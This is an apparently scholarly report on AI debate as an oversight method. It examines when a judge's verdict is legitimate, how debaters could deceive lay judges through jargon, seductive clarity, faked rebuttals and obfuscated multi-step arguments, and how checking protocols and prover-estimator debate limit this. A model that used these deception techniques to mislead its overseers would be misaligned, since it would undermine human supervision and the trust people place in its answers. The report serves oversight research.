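Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions like Tarsney's include simple and less dangerous forms of deception. Berger proposes a narrower category, strategic deception, in which a system causes a false belief because it wants the other party to hold that belief, while itself believing the opposite. "Wants" and "believes" refer to any internal states that guide behaviour as desires and beliefs do. This category may help find dangerous debaters, but a debater's intentions matter little to whether a verdict is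 legitimate.

### Persuading one audience and convincing every rational being

In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), the philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca described a different better-placed judge, the universal audience, which consists of all rational beings. They called an argument "persuasive" if it "only claims validity for a particular audience", and "convincing" if it "presumes to gain the adherence of every rational being". *Persuade, Convince*, a reference entry by the French research group ICAR, notes that these meanings are stipulated, since the two words are often interchangeable in everyday speech.

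*Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002) discusses the phrase that describes this audience's agreement as "a matter, not of fact, but of right". A speaker who addresses a universal audience does not expect everyone to agree, but thinks that everyone who understands the reasons ought to. On this view, Alice's formula is a convincing argument even though it does not persuade her judge. Her jargon persuades the judge but could not convince a universal audience, because it works only on people who feel ignorant. Her count of the patients can both persuade the judge and convince a universal audience.

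Nobody can consult the universal audience, because speakers imagine it from what they know of other people. According to McMaster University's seminar notes on the book, a speaker who meets disagreement can disqualify the dissenters or, if there are too many, appeal to an elite audience instead. Bob, for example, could say that any rational person can see that 95% is right and that anyone who disagrees is confused. One comment in the notes adds that even a universal audience may accept bad arguments, because the speaker who imagines it can be wrong about what is reasonable.

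*Perelman's Universal Audience* presents a dilemma from the philosopher James Crosswhite. Either the universal audience is so abstract that its agreement means little, or it reflects the views of a particular culture or group. According to the University of Notre Dame Press summary of *The New Rhetoric*, Perelman allowed that God, all reasonable and competent people, someone deliberating alone or an elite might embody the ideal.

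Both sides of a dispute can appeal to a universal audience. After the British Law Lords gave General Pinochet immunity for crimes committed before 1988, a victim of torture in Chile wrote an open letter to the home secretary. *Perelman's Universal Audience* describes the law as claiming the assent of the whole rational community, while the letter appealed against it to the conscience of every human being. The idea of a universal audience helps explain what each side claimed, but it does not determine who was right.

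Tarsney's better-placed judge is a particular person who keeps their own tastes and whose opinion experimenters could at least estimate. Two people choosing between Alaska and Bali might reach opposite conclusions in semi-ideal conditions without either being mistaken, so a universal audience could not choose for both of them.

### Endorsing a belief and endorsing how one came to hold it

Other recent work on AI persuasion uses related tests but differs over what the person must approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people "authentically endorse their new beliefs". It adds that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's rational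 scrutiny, so the test depends on the actual person's reasoning rather than that of an improved version of them.

*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance for Anthropic's model Claude that defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". Being better placed here means understanding what is happening in the conversation, which doesn't require having studied its subject.

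A human judge who later studies the subject might agree with 17% and still object to how Alice bullied them into it. On Tarsney's test, Alice did not deceive this judge about the disease. A stricter version would require the judge to endorse both the belief and the way they came to hold it, so Alice's win would not be legitimate. The stricter version suits training better because training reinforces the method along with the answer. Claude's guidance has a similar effect through a separate rule. Alice's jargon would not meet its definition of deception, because 17% is true, but the guidance also limits Claude to legitimate means such as evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments.

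Even so, a judge's later approval can be poor evidence that the persuasion was legitimate. A person who has spent two years in a cult may endorse both its teachings and its recruitment methods. The test is useful only if the change that puts the judge in a better position is not itself manipulative.

### Which improvements count

Information and time may not be enough to put a judge in a better position. A judge could read everything available about screening tests and still insist on 95%. Tarsney's conditions allow this because they don't assume that people reason well. But if Alice's count would have convinced the same judge of 17%, she would have moved it away from the belief it would endorse under those conditions, and her clear and correct argument would be deceptive by Tarsney's standard.

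One can avoid this result by also improving the judge's reasoning, but then someone has to decide what good reasoning is, which Tarsney wanted to avoid. Deciding is easy for a calculation about 10,000 patients but harder when the dispute is over how much weight to give an untested theory or a small risk of disaster, where experts reason differently.

Choosing the information is not neutral either, because public records contain errors and propaganda, and someone has to decide which records are relevant. If they include Bob's favourite misleading article, the better-placed judge will read it too. Tarsney can reply that this judge will also see criticism of the article and have time to compare the two, but that reply works only if someone has written the criticism.

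### The order of the evidence and the judge's values

People's conclusions may also depend on the order in which they learn things. A resident deciding whether a town should allow a chemical plant may see the promised jobs as a bribe if they read about accidents first, but see the accidents as a manageable risk if they read about unemployment first. They could reach opposite views after reading the same documents. There would then be no single belief that the better-placed resident would endorse, and one speech could move the actual resident closer to one of these views and further from the other.

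For a calculation, we can reasonably expect the order of reading to stop mattering once the judge has enough time. There is less reason to expect this when a question involves weighing jobs against danger. A cautious rule would condemn an argument only if it led the judge away from a conclusion they would reach under every reasonable order of reading. Many arguments would then be neither legitimate nor illegitimate.

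An improved judge may also want different things from the actual judge. Suppose someone asks which of two cheap wines to buy for dinner. After years of wine training, the same person might dislike both and recommend a bottle that costs four times as much. They would know more about wine, but they would also have different tastes from the person who asked.

Tarsney's idea of an adviser helps here, because a good adviser would consider what the buyer currently enjoys, but it helps less if the expert has come to think that a taste for cheap wine is not worth satisfying. Small improvements are less likely to cause this kind of change, which supports Tarsney's modest conditions. A further option is to improve the judge in small steps and ask for its approval before each one. But many small steps can add up to a large change, and the original judge might never have approved of the result.

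### Measuring what a better-placed judge would think

Tarsney would like to evaluate whole AI systems with his three measurements, but estimates that evaluating a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work. Developers can also produce new variants of a model cheaply, so he considers the method unrealistic at scale. He suggests using such measurements to train separate AI systems that add context to misleading statements. Training would reward them when their effect on people's beliefs matched the observed results of sustained inquiry.

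The perspective of a better-placed judge is also a hard standard to apply to debate, because people want to use debate where they cannot easily put the judge in a better position. If they could, they might just ask that judge for the answer. The standard is therefore more useful for auditing a sample of debates than for deciding each one.

Deliberative polls offer a partial substitute for the better-placed judge. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens gives its opinions on some policies, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the policies in small groups, questions competing experts and then gives its opinions again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses four of these polls from the United States, covering 65 proposals. In its experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six language models, either about some of these proposals or, in the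 control group, about travel.

On average, conversations with the models about the proposals shifted opinion in similar directions to the polls, and the researchers found no evidence of this in the control group. But individual opinions changed differently. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of people's views fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after conversations with the models, though the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 in the polls but did not narrow with the models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but have not confirmed this.

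The study is therefore weak evidence about any particular argument. An average can move in the right direction while many individuals move away from the view they would have reached by deliberating. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar shifts don't imply similar mechanisms, and advise against using the benchmark as a training target. They also acknowledge that the experts who write the briefing materials cannot choose the content from a "view from nowhere", and that a model may sometimes inform people better than a poll would.

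A judge could also ask a debater whether a day of independent research would change the judge's mind. Evans and colleagues (2021) propose that users ask a truthful system this question. Tarsney doubts that this is enough protection, because people may not think to ask, and a capable system might discourage the question or answer it misleadingly. In a debate, the opponent could challenge a misleading answer, but the judge would then have another dispute to settle.

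### When the actual judge's view can set the standard

A better-placed judge is rarely available, so we need to know when the actual judge is good enough. Four conditions are plausible criteria: the question concerns the judge's own aims, the debaters can supply what the judge lacks, the verdict survives further objections, and the judge's errors are not systematic. Parts of these conditions come from existing work, but the full list and its use here are this report's reconstruction.

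The judge's view helps determine which answer is right only when the question is about the judge's own aims. On other questions, the actual judge's verdict is still a good guide to what the same judge would endorse if better placed, as long as the other three conditions all hold.

### The question concerns the judge's own aims

If Alice and Bob argue about where the judge should go on holiday, the answer depends on what the judge wants. A judge who has heard both sides and still prefers warm beaches to glaciers has not made a mistake that an expert could correct. But the judge's view cannot settle whether its passport will arrive in time for the trip, because that does not depend on what the judge wants.

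The condition fails in the medical example because the judge's preferences can't change how many of those who test positive are ill. It also fails when the aims are someone else's. A judge deciding whether an elderly neighbour would be happier in a care home may know the neighbour well, but the neighbour's wishes set the standard.

Tarsney refuses to measure people against someone else's idea of the good, which supports this condition. But he applies his standard to all beliefs and choices, so restricting it to the judge's own aims is a reconstruction of his view.

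### The debaters can supply what the judge lacks

The actual judge's view can also set the standard if the debaters can supply what it lacks through steps the judge already has reason to accept. Alice does this when she counts the patients, so a textbook would add little on this question.

It is different if the question is whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. A radiologist may recognise it through a skill learned from thousands of earlier images. A debater can point to the shadow's edges and explain why they look suspicious, but a short debate can't give the judge that skill. The judge may have good reason to trust the radiologist, but then the radiologist's reliability sets the standard, rather than the judge's own view of the image.

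The condition extends Dummett's ideal of arguing only from laws that both sides accept, but using that ideal to decide when a judge's view is authoritative is a reconstruction.

### The verdict survives further objections

A verdict has more authority if the judge keeps it after hearing the opponent's further objections. Suppose Bob objects that Alice chose 10,000 people arbitrarily. She repeats the count with 100,000 and finds that 990 of the 5,940 positive results are correct, again one in six. Bob then says that people with symptoms are more likely to take the test, but the question was about a person chosen at random. The judge still answers 17% and now better understands why these objections fail.

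The condition fails if the judge votes after Bob's opening and would have changed its mind after hearing Alice's count. It also fails for a judge that always sides with the last speaker, because its verdict depends on when the debate stops.

The clearest source for this condition is *Perelman's Universal Audience*, which holds that one can judge the quality of an argument only afterwards, by how well it resists attempts at refutation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* similarly requires that evidence withstand a person's scrutiny. Neither work uses the idea to decide whose perspective should count. Surviving objections is also not enough on its own, because a judge who ignores every objection will never change their verdict.

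### The judge's errors are not systematic

Suppose each judge gives the right answer to a question 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of 11 such judges will be right about 92% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each judge right only 30% of the time, the majority will be right only about 8% of the time. Adding more judges then makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

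The condition holds when a judge has to add two numbers in a dispute over a long sum. People sometimes slip, but a second attempt usually reveals the mistake. The condition fails when the same judge has to estimate the chance of illness directly from a test's error rates, because many people err in the same direction. A judge can therefore meet the condition on one question and fail it on another in the same debate. If Alice can replace the estimate with a series of simple counts, she moves the dispute to questions that this judge answers more reliably.

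Existing work identifies the problem but does not state this condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how debate would work if the human oracle answered some questions wrongly. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and they separate biased and context-sensitive judgement from plural and contested values. The separation matters because judges can agree systematically without being in error, as when most prefer Bali to Alaska.

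### When a model stands in for people

A language model that judges on people's behalf cannot by itself meet the condition about the judge's own aims. Suppose developers use a small model to decide whether a particular user would prefer Alaska or Bali. The question is about what the user wants, so the model has to answer a factual question about somebody else, and it may get the answer wrong. Any preferences the model may have are irrelevant to what the user wants.

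The model may still meet the other conditions. If it can follow a count of the patients, keeps its verdict when challenged and makes only random errors, its view of the medical test could be as good as a person's. For the holiday, its verdict has authority only to the extent that it has good evidence about the user, such as their past choices or stated wishes. Without that evidence, Alice and Bob can win by appealing to the model's stereotype of what tourists like. Asking the user once could correct the stereotype, which would probably persist even if we asked the model eight times, as Kenton and colleagues did in their training runs.

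## When a judge may rely on reasoning it cannot follow

On the fifth view of legitimacy, a debater may win with reasoning that the judge cannot follow, provided the judge has good grounds for relying on the debater. Similarly, a patient who accepts a radiologist's reading of an X-ray may have no evidence of their own that the shadow is a tumour, but good evidence that the radiologist would know. This view allows some verdicts that the rule against begging the question forbids. For example, a judge with only school mathematics could accept Fermat's Last Theorem from someone it has reason to trust.

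Reliance is harder for the judge in a debate because the two speakers contradict each other and both claim to know the answer. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge, hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to. Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that this principle cannot help a listener choose between two incompatible claims.

### A novice and two experts

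Goldman asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other while remaining a novice. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or isn't confident enough in them to judge the experts by them. Scientists are better placed, because they can judge a colleague partly by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own.

Much of what the experts say is esoteric, Goldman's term for statements whose truth the novice cannot determine. The novice also struggles to judge how strongly an expert's evidence supports the conclusion, especially when the other expert denies that it does.

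An expert's argument can still justify the novice's belief, either directly or indirectly. Direct justification requires the novice to have good reason to believe the premises and to see that they support the conclusion, as when the judge follows Alice's count of the patients. In indirect justification, the novice infers from how the expert argues that the expert knows more than her opponent, and then that her conclusion is probably right. John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a layperson can lack those reasons and still have reason to think they are good.

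Suppose two radiologists disagree about the shadow. The first rebuts every piece of evidence the second offers, but the second never answers the first's evidence. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but Goldman thinks the novice may still take this pattern as an inconclusive sign that the first radiologist knows more. Quick and fluent answers are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are. Success in a dispute therefore indicates expertise only when greater knowledge is a better explanation for it than practice at arguing.

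### Other evidence about the experts

The experts' arguments are one of Goldman's five sources of evidence. The others are the experts' track records, their interests and biases, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), and agreement from additional experts.

Agreement counts only to the extent that the experts are independent. Let H be the claim that the shadow is a tumour, and suppose experts X and Y both assert it. The novice should multiply the odds of H by

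[P(X asserts H | H) / P(X asserts H | not H)] × [P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and not H)]

Suppose X reports a tumour in 80% of cases with one and 20% of cases without. The first ratio is 4, so X's report of a tumour takes a novice from even odds to 80% confidence that there is one. If Y is equally accurate and judges independently, the second ratio is also 4, and Y's agreement raises the novice's confidence to 94%. If Y repeats whatever X says, the second ratio is 1 and the novice stays at 80%. If Y examines X's reasons and agrees 90% of the time when X is right but 60% when X is wrong, the second ratio is 1.5 and Y's agreement raises the novice's confidence to 86%.

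Goldman concludes that a guru's followers, however many, add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Coady, in *When Experts Disagree*, objects that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption.

A novice can often learn about an expert's interests more easily than about the expert's competence. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

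An expert's track record may be a novice's best source of evidence, but a novice seems unable to tell which of the expert's past answers were right. Goldman replies that a novice may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it easily later. Few people today could work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Similarly, a biopsy can show whether a radiologist read a scan correctly. Once novices have verified some experts this way, those experts can vouch for others.

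### Courts and intellectual due process

Brewer (1998), in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process*, is more pessimistic. He imagines that mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and that twelve non-mathematicians hear both sides and decide. This is uncomfortably similar to what happens in United States courts when a lay jury chooses between scientific witnesses.

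Brewer argues that a person needs to understand the aims and methods of science to choose between such witnesses without being arbitrary. Most judges and juries lack this understanding, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour. In his view, these give them no adequate reason to believe one witness over the other, so their choice is "epistemically arbitrary". A legal conclusion that depends on this choice is often arbitrary too, and therefore unjustified in law. Such decisions violate a norm that Brewer calls intellectual due process. A party can be denied it even after a hearing before an impartial jury that reaches the correct verdict.

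*Expertise on Trial* (2018) describes several remedies that American courts have tried. For most of the nineteenth century, courts admitted qualified experts freely and relied on cross-examination to expose bad testimony, much as AI debate relies on an opponent. By the end of the century, partisan experts who contradicted each other had damaged public confidence in the system. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court required scientific methods to be generally accepted by the relevant scientists. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to assess reliability themselves, using signs such as error rates and peer review. Chief Justice Rehnquist complained that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists".

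In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng proposes that instead of deciding whether drug A causes disease X, a court should decide whether the scientific community believes that it does. A lay judge could answer the second question more competently, and two AI debaters could argue about it with quotations and surveys. But the rule doesn't help with questions that no community of experts has studied, and developers want debate partly for such questions.

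### How a debater can imitate knowledge

The strongest objection to the fifth view is that a speaker can show the signs of knowledge without having it. Goldman, citing Brewer, notes that demeanour is an especially bad guide where people pay highly for it, as they did in the time of the sophists and still do in adversarial legal systems. Training a debater on verdicts creates the same kind of incentive, because if sounding like a radiologist wins votes, the debater will learn to sound like one whether or not it can read a scan.

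Debaters can also fake rebuttals. A novice cannot tell a sound rebuttal from a string of technical phrases, so a debater can avoid the silence that exposed the second radiologist by always replying with something. If both debaters learn to do this, neither will appear to be losing.

Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, gives reasons to doubt that a judge is safer when it feels it has understood an argument. People have limited time and attention, so they need a rough signal that they have thought about something enough. He proposes that the feeling of clarity is one such signal. We keep investigating when we are confused and stop when the matter feels clear. A manipulator who can create that feeling without the understanding can therefore end an inquiry before anyone finds the flaw in the argument.

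When people come to understand something, it usually makes sense suddenly, and they then find it easier to sort new cases, explain them and talk about them. A manipulator who wants to imitate this experience needs a scheme with simple categories and a ready explanation for everything. An honest explanation has to be accurate, but a manipulator can design the scheme purely for its appeal, and it needs to hold up only until the listener stops investigating. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories and institutional scores that reduce something complicated, such as the quality of a university course, to a number. He offers the account as a plausible hypothesis that unifies findings from psychology, history and sociology, and he calls for more empirical work.

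Nguyen contrasts this seduction with epistemic intimidation, which makes people afraid or uncomfortable to think otherwise. Alice's speech about competent epidemiologists intimidates the judge, while Bob's subtraction seduces it because the argument is short, uses a familiar operation and leaves nothing unexplained. The judge never feels the confusion that would make it look further. Bob could also warn that Alice will try to complicate a simple matter with thousands of imaginary patients, so that she would confirm his prediction when she started counting. Nguyen describes conspiracy theories that are protected in the same way, by predictions of the criticism they will receive.

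His remedy is to become suspicious of ideas that seem a little too satisfying, as people have learned to be with food engineered to be delicious. This suspicion helps if it leads the judge to investigate further. A judge who only marked down clear arguments would penalize Alice's count as much as Bob's subtraction, because both are easy to follow. The judge can tell them apart by checking what each number refers to, which is again direct justification.

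### When both speakers are copies of one model

Irving and colleagues suggested having one model play both sides. This makes the debate fairer, but it removes most of the differences between speakers that Goldman's novice looks for.

| Source of evidence | What it tells a judge about two copies trained to win |
|---|---|
| Arguments | The better performance cannot come from greater expertise, because the copies have the same abilities |
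| Agreement | Further copies mostly repeat the same errors |
| Credentials | Any test score belongs to both |
| Interests | Both gain by winning |
| Track record | Both have the same record, apart from the sides they drew |

The judge can still learn something from the debaters' performances, because if equally able debaters argue opposite sides and one does better, the winning side may have been easier to defend. That is evidence of truth only if true answers are easier to defend before this judge, which is the claim the first standard depends on. Goldman infers expertise from performance and truth from expertise, but a better performance doesn't show greater expertise when the debaters are equally able. The fifth standard therefore no longer gives the judge a separate reason to believe the winner.

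Agreement regains some value as evidence if the judge consults a model that makes different mistakes. A model from another developer may still make the same ones. Goldman notes that people in one field often share influences even when they haven't influenced each other, and the same may be true of models trained on much the same text. The judge can also still consider the debaters' interests, because a point that a debater concedes against its own side is better evidence than one it asserts in its favour.

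The track record is most useful when the judge applies it to the whole procedure. Suppose debaters have debated 200 scans, and biopsies later showed that the winner was right in 180 cases. The judge then has reason to assign a probability of about 90% to the winner's answer on the next scan, even if it understood none of the arguments. This holds only if the next scan resembles the earlier ones, further training has not changed the debaters, and they argue the same way when no biopsy will follow. The last condition is hard to establish for debaters that were rewarded for winning during training.

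The record would be just as good if the winners had intimidated the judge in all 200 debates, so this reliance can be legitimate on the fifth view even when it is illegitimate on the third.

### Checking an answer without following the reasoning

A judge that accepts a debater's objection on trust is in the position of Goldman's novice. Sometimes it can do better by testing the answer directly. In theoretical computer science, an interactive proof lets a weak verifier question a powerful prover that it does not trust. Zhang and colleagues adapt the idea to a person who questions one language model, with no opponent, and never sees how the model reached its answer.

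In one of their examples, Alice says that she has multiplied two 20-by-20 matrices (grids of numbers) and presents the result.

1. The judge writes down a random list of 20 zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies Alice's result by this list. Separately, it multiplies the second original matrix by the list, and then the first original matrix by what comes out.
3. If Alice's result is right, the two answers always match. If even one entry is wrong, they differ for at least half of all possible lists.

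A wrong result therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such checks, and Alice cannot improve those odds by sounding confident.

People make mistakes when they carry out checks, and Zhang and colleagues allow for this. Let q be the most often that a correctly performed check can pass a false claim, and c the least often that the person performs the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

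q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ each time a check passes. They accept the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is how much risk of accepting a false claim they will tolerate. They reject it if a check fails or if a fixed number of rounds runs out.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the model says and however it adapts. If the claim is true, the probability of acceptance is at least the product of c × a over the rounds needed, where a is the lowest rate at which an honest model answers adequately. The rounds do not have to be independent.

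If the judge can make mistakes, adding checks strengthens the guarantee against accepting a wrong result but weakens the guarantee of accepting a correct one. To limit the risk of accepting a wrong result to 5%, the score has to reach 20, which takes five matrix checks if the judge never makes a mistake. If it performs each check correctly only 90% of the time, q̄ is 0.55 and it needs six. Even if Alice answers perfectly, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct result is then only 0.9⁶, or 53%.

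The results depend on several conditions:

- The claim is definitely true or false and stays the same throughout the review.
- Each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model replies.
- The person's minimum reliability holds after every possible conversation.
- For a true claim, the model answers adequately often enough, and the person can collect enough evidence before the rounds run out.

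Several small checks can be more reliable than one large one. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with assumed reliability figures. A person who multiplies the matrices directly could accept a wrong result up to 6.2% of the time. With five random checks, that limit falls to 3.3%, and the person would still accept a correct result at least 91% of the time. But direct multiplication would also meet both of their targets if it were somewhat less taxing than they assume.

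Other claims are much harder to test. A conference schedule with ten sessions has 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once. If only one requirement is broken, a random check has a 1% chance of landing on it. A person who checks correctly 90% of the time would need 332 random checks to cut the risk of missing it to 5%, so checking all 100 requirements once makes more sense. An opponent could save the judge most of this work by pointing to the conflict, but the judge would then depend on the opponent to find it.

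Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, without human participants, the prescribed checks or the scoring rule. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers that Haiku accepted without Sonnet changing them were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6.1% of runs. When the researchers also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed it to keep its defence convincing, the rate was 9.1%, but the difference could easily be chance.

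On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the same pair did no better than an indiscriminate judge. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's false initial answers unchanged and 25% of its true ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood.

A person's reliability may also depend on the speaker. It must stay at or above the minimum, c, even when a model gives accurate replies that make the check harder, and an average success rate across many people does not show that it will. If Alice's jargon makes a judge lose track of the arithmetic, or feel too foolish to record a mismatch, the judge's reliability falls below c and the guarantee no longer applies.

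## Whether sound reasoning can be broken into steps the judge can check

A judge who cannot follow how a debater multiplied two matrices can still test the result with random checks. Most arguments about medicine, physics or policy have no similar test. To convince a weaker judge of such an argument without asking for trust, a debater has to break it into steps small enough for the judge to check.

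If debaters could always break sound arguments into steps the judge can check, the five standards of legitimacy would seldom conflict in practice. Whoever was right could win with an argument that survives attack, assumes nothing in dispute, puts no pressure on the judge and would still satisfy the same judge after a week of study, and nobody would need to take a speaker's word for anything. Experiments with human debaters in 2019 and 2020 gave reasons to doubt that debaters can always do this.

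### Physics puzzles before lay judges

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose puzzles need a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. People who understood the puzzles argued both sides, and the researchers wanted a judge to be able to read a debate and decide within ten minutes. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (December 2020) that workers from an online platform judged poorly, partly because they were inattentive. The researchers then accepted as judges only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

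Dishonest debaters dodged questions in free-form debates, so the researchers introduced the rounds of claims and objections described earlier. A debater had 250 characters for a claim and its supporting points. This made it harder to change the subject but easier to exploit ambiguous words.

In one debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does displace more water, but the tub would overflow only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack. Explaining the trick in 250 characters was hard, and the judge could not just punish ambiguity, because honest debaters also had to use short, ambiguous phrases.

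The remedy was cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a copy of the opponent that doesn't know which step is under attack, so the copy has to pick one meaning. Since nobody can copy a person, the researchers suggested that a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

Barnes and Christiano describe two further problems. First, a debater could make several true claims that together suggested something false, leaving the opponent no false claim to attack. To address this, they added a question to each round about which answer its claims really supported. Second, a debater could gain by overstating confidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, then in 98% of cases a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98%. Scoring the accuracy of the stated probabilities, rather than only counting wins, removes this advantage.

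These remedies all depend on the honest debater knowing where the opponent's argument goes wrong. Barnes did not know this when she argued both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe squirts further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not fault it.

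### A thousand steps, one of them wrong

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a dishonest debater could build what they called an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. Such an argument fails because of a few flawed steps. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are flawed.

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% likely to be right, and all of them must hold. The chance that they all hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The argument therefore probably contains an error, even though a judge who examines any one step has good reason to accept it. If exactly one step is wrong and Bob has no idea which, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it with one guess. If the judge checks 100 steps for him, there is still a 90% chance that the wrong step is not among them.

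This is a problem for the rule against begging the question. The judge may have an independent reason to accept each step, so no single step breaks the rule. But having good reason to accept each of 1,000 steps doesn't give the judge good reason to accept all of them together.

Barnes and Christiano show how to construct such arguments in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of her claims is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, and Bob has to guess which.

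Alice can then split each claim again. To defend a claim C, she picks a new uncertain statement B and asserts "if B, then C" and "if that conditional is true, then C is true". When C is true, both parts are true. When C is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 small claims, of which one is false. Bob could always tell which half was wrong in the earlier dispute over a sum, but here he would have to settle a series of questions that neither debater can answer.

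### Why honest and dishonest debaters look alike

In two hypothetical debates, Alice gives an argument of 1,000 steps. In the first, her conclusion is false, and Bob truthfully says that there must be an error but he can't find it. In the second, her argument is correct, and a dishonest Bob says the same thing. In both debates, the judge hears Alice vouch for every step and Bob give each one a small chance of being wrong. If the judge checks a step, it is certain to hold in the correct argument and almost certain to hold in the flawed one.

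A judge who distrusts all long arguments in which every step matters will also distrust many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 steps when it was less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final step, and they thought this was probably unreasonable to ask.

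Another possible but unreliable sign of dishonesty is that Alice's argument is not the reason she believes her answer. An honest expert often reaches a conclusion by intuition or a shortcut that the judge would not accept, and then has to construct a different argument for the debate.

Bob's best hope is to convince the judge that he couldn't be expected to find the error even if there is one, and sometimes he can. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number has factors, but finding a range that contains one would mean making progress on factoring the number, a problem so hard that encryption depends on it. A judge who knows this will not count Bob's failure to identify the range against him. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano do not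 think that their own version of the example would defeat debate. In the physics debates, however, an expert might suspect an argument only because of intuition built up over many examples, which the expert could not pass on to the judge.

This limits what the theorems about fair contests can guarantee. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 result, a judge needs to read only a few bits of a vast computation, because Bob points to the error. The judge wouldn't need to read any more of an obfuscated argument, but Bob can't locate an error to point to. Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust a long argument that survives a debate only if it is small enough for a search to find any single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

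### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob only has to be honest about how uncertain he is, and no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for them.

1. Alice answers yes or no to the question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw using Bob's probability then produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
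2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining them.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim. If it has moved in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the change. If it has moved the other way, she loses.
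4. Alice chooses the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for that subclaim.
5. When the claims are small enough, the judge decides the last one. Alice gains or loses by the distance between Bob's probability and the verdict, depending on whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Each round also multiplies the stakes by ρ, a number fixed in advance, so that Bob later loses more from an early lie than he gained from it.

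Suppose the question is whether most studies of a drug find that it works, the correct answer is yes, and ρ is 4. With one round of subclaims, the initial reward is 1/16, changes in Bob's probability are weighted by 1/4, and the judge's verdict is weighted by 1. If Bob is honest, he gives a probability of 1 throughout, so Alice earns only the initial 1/16.

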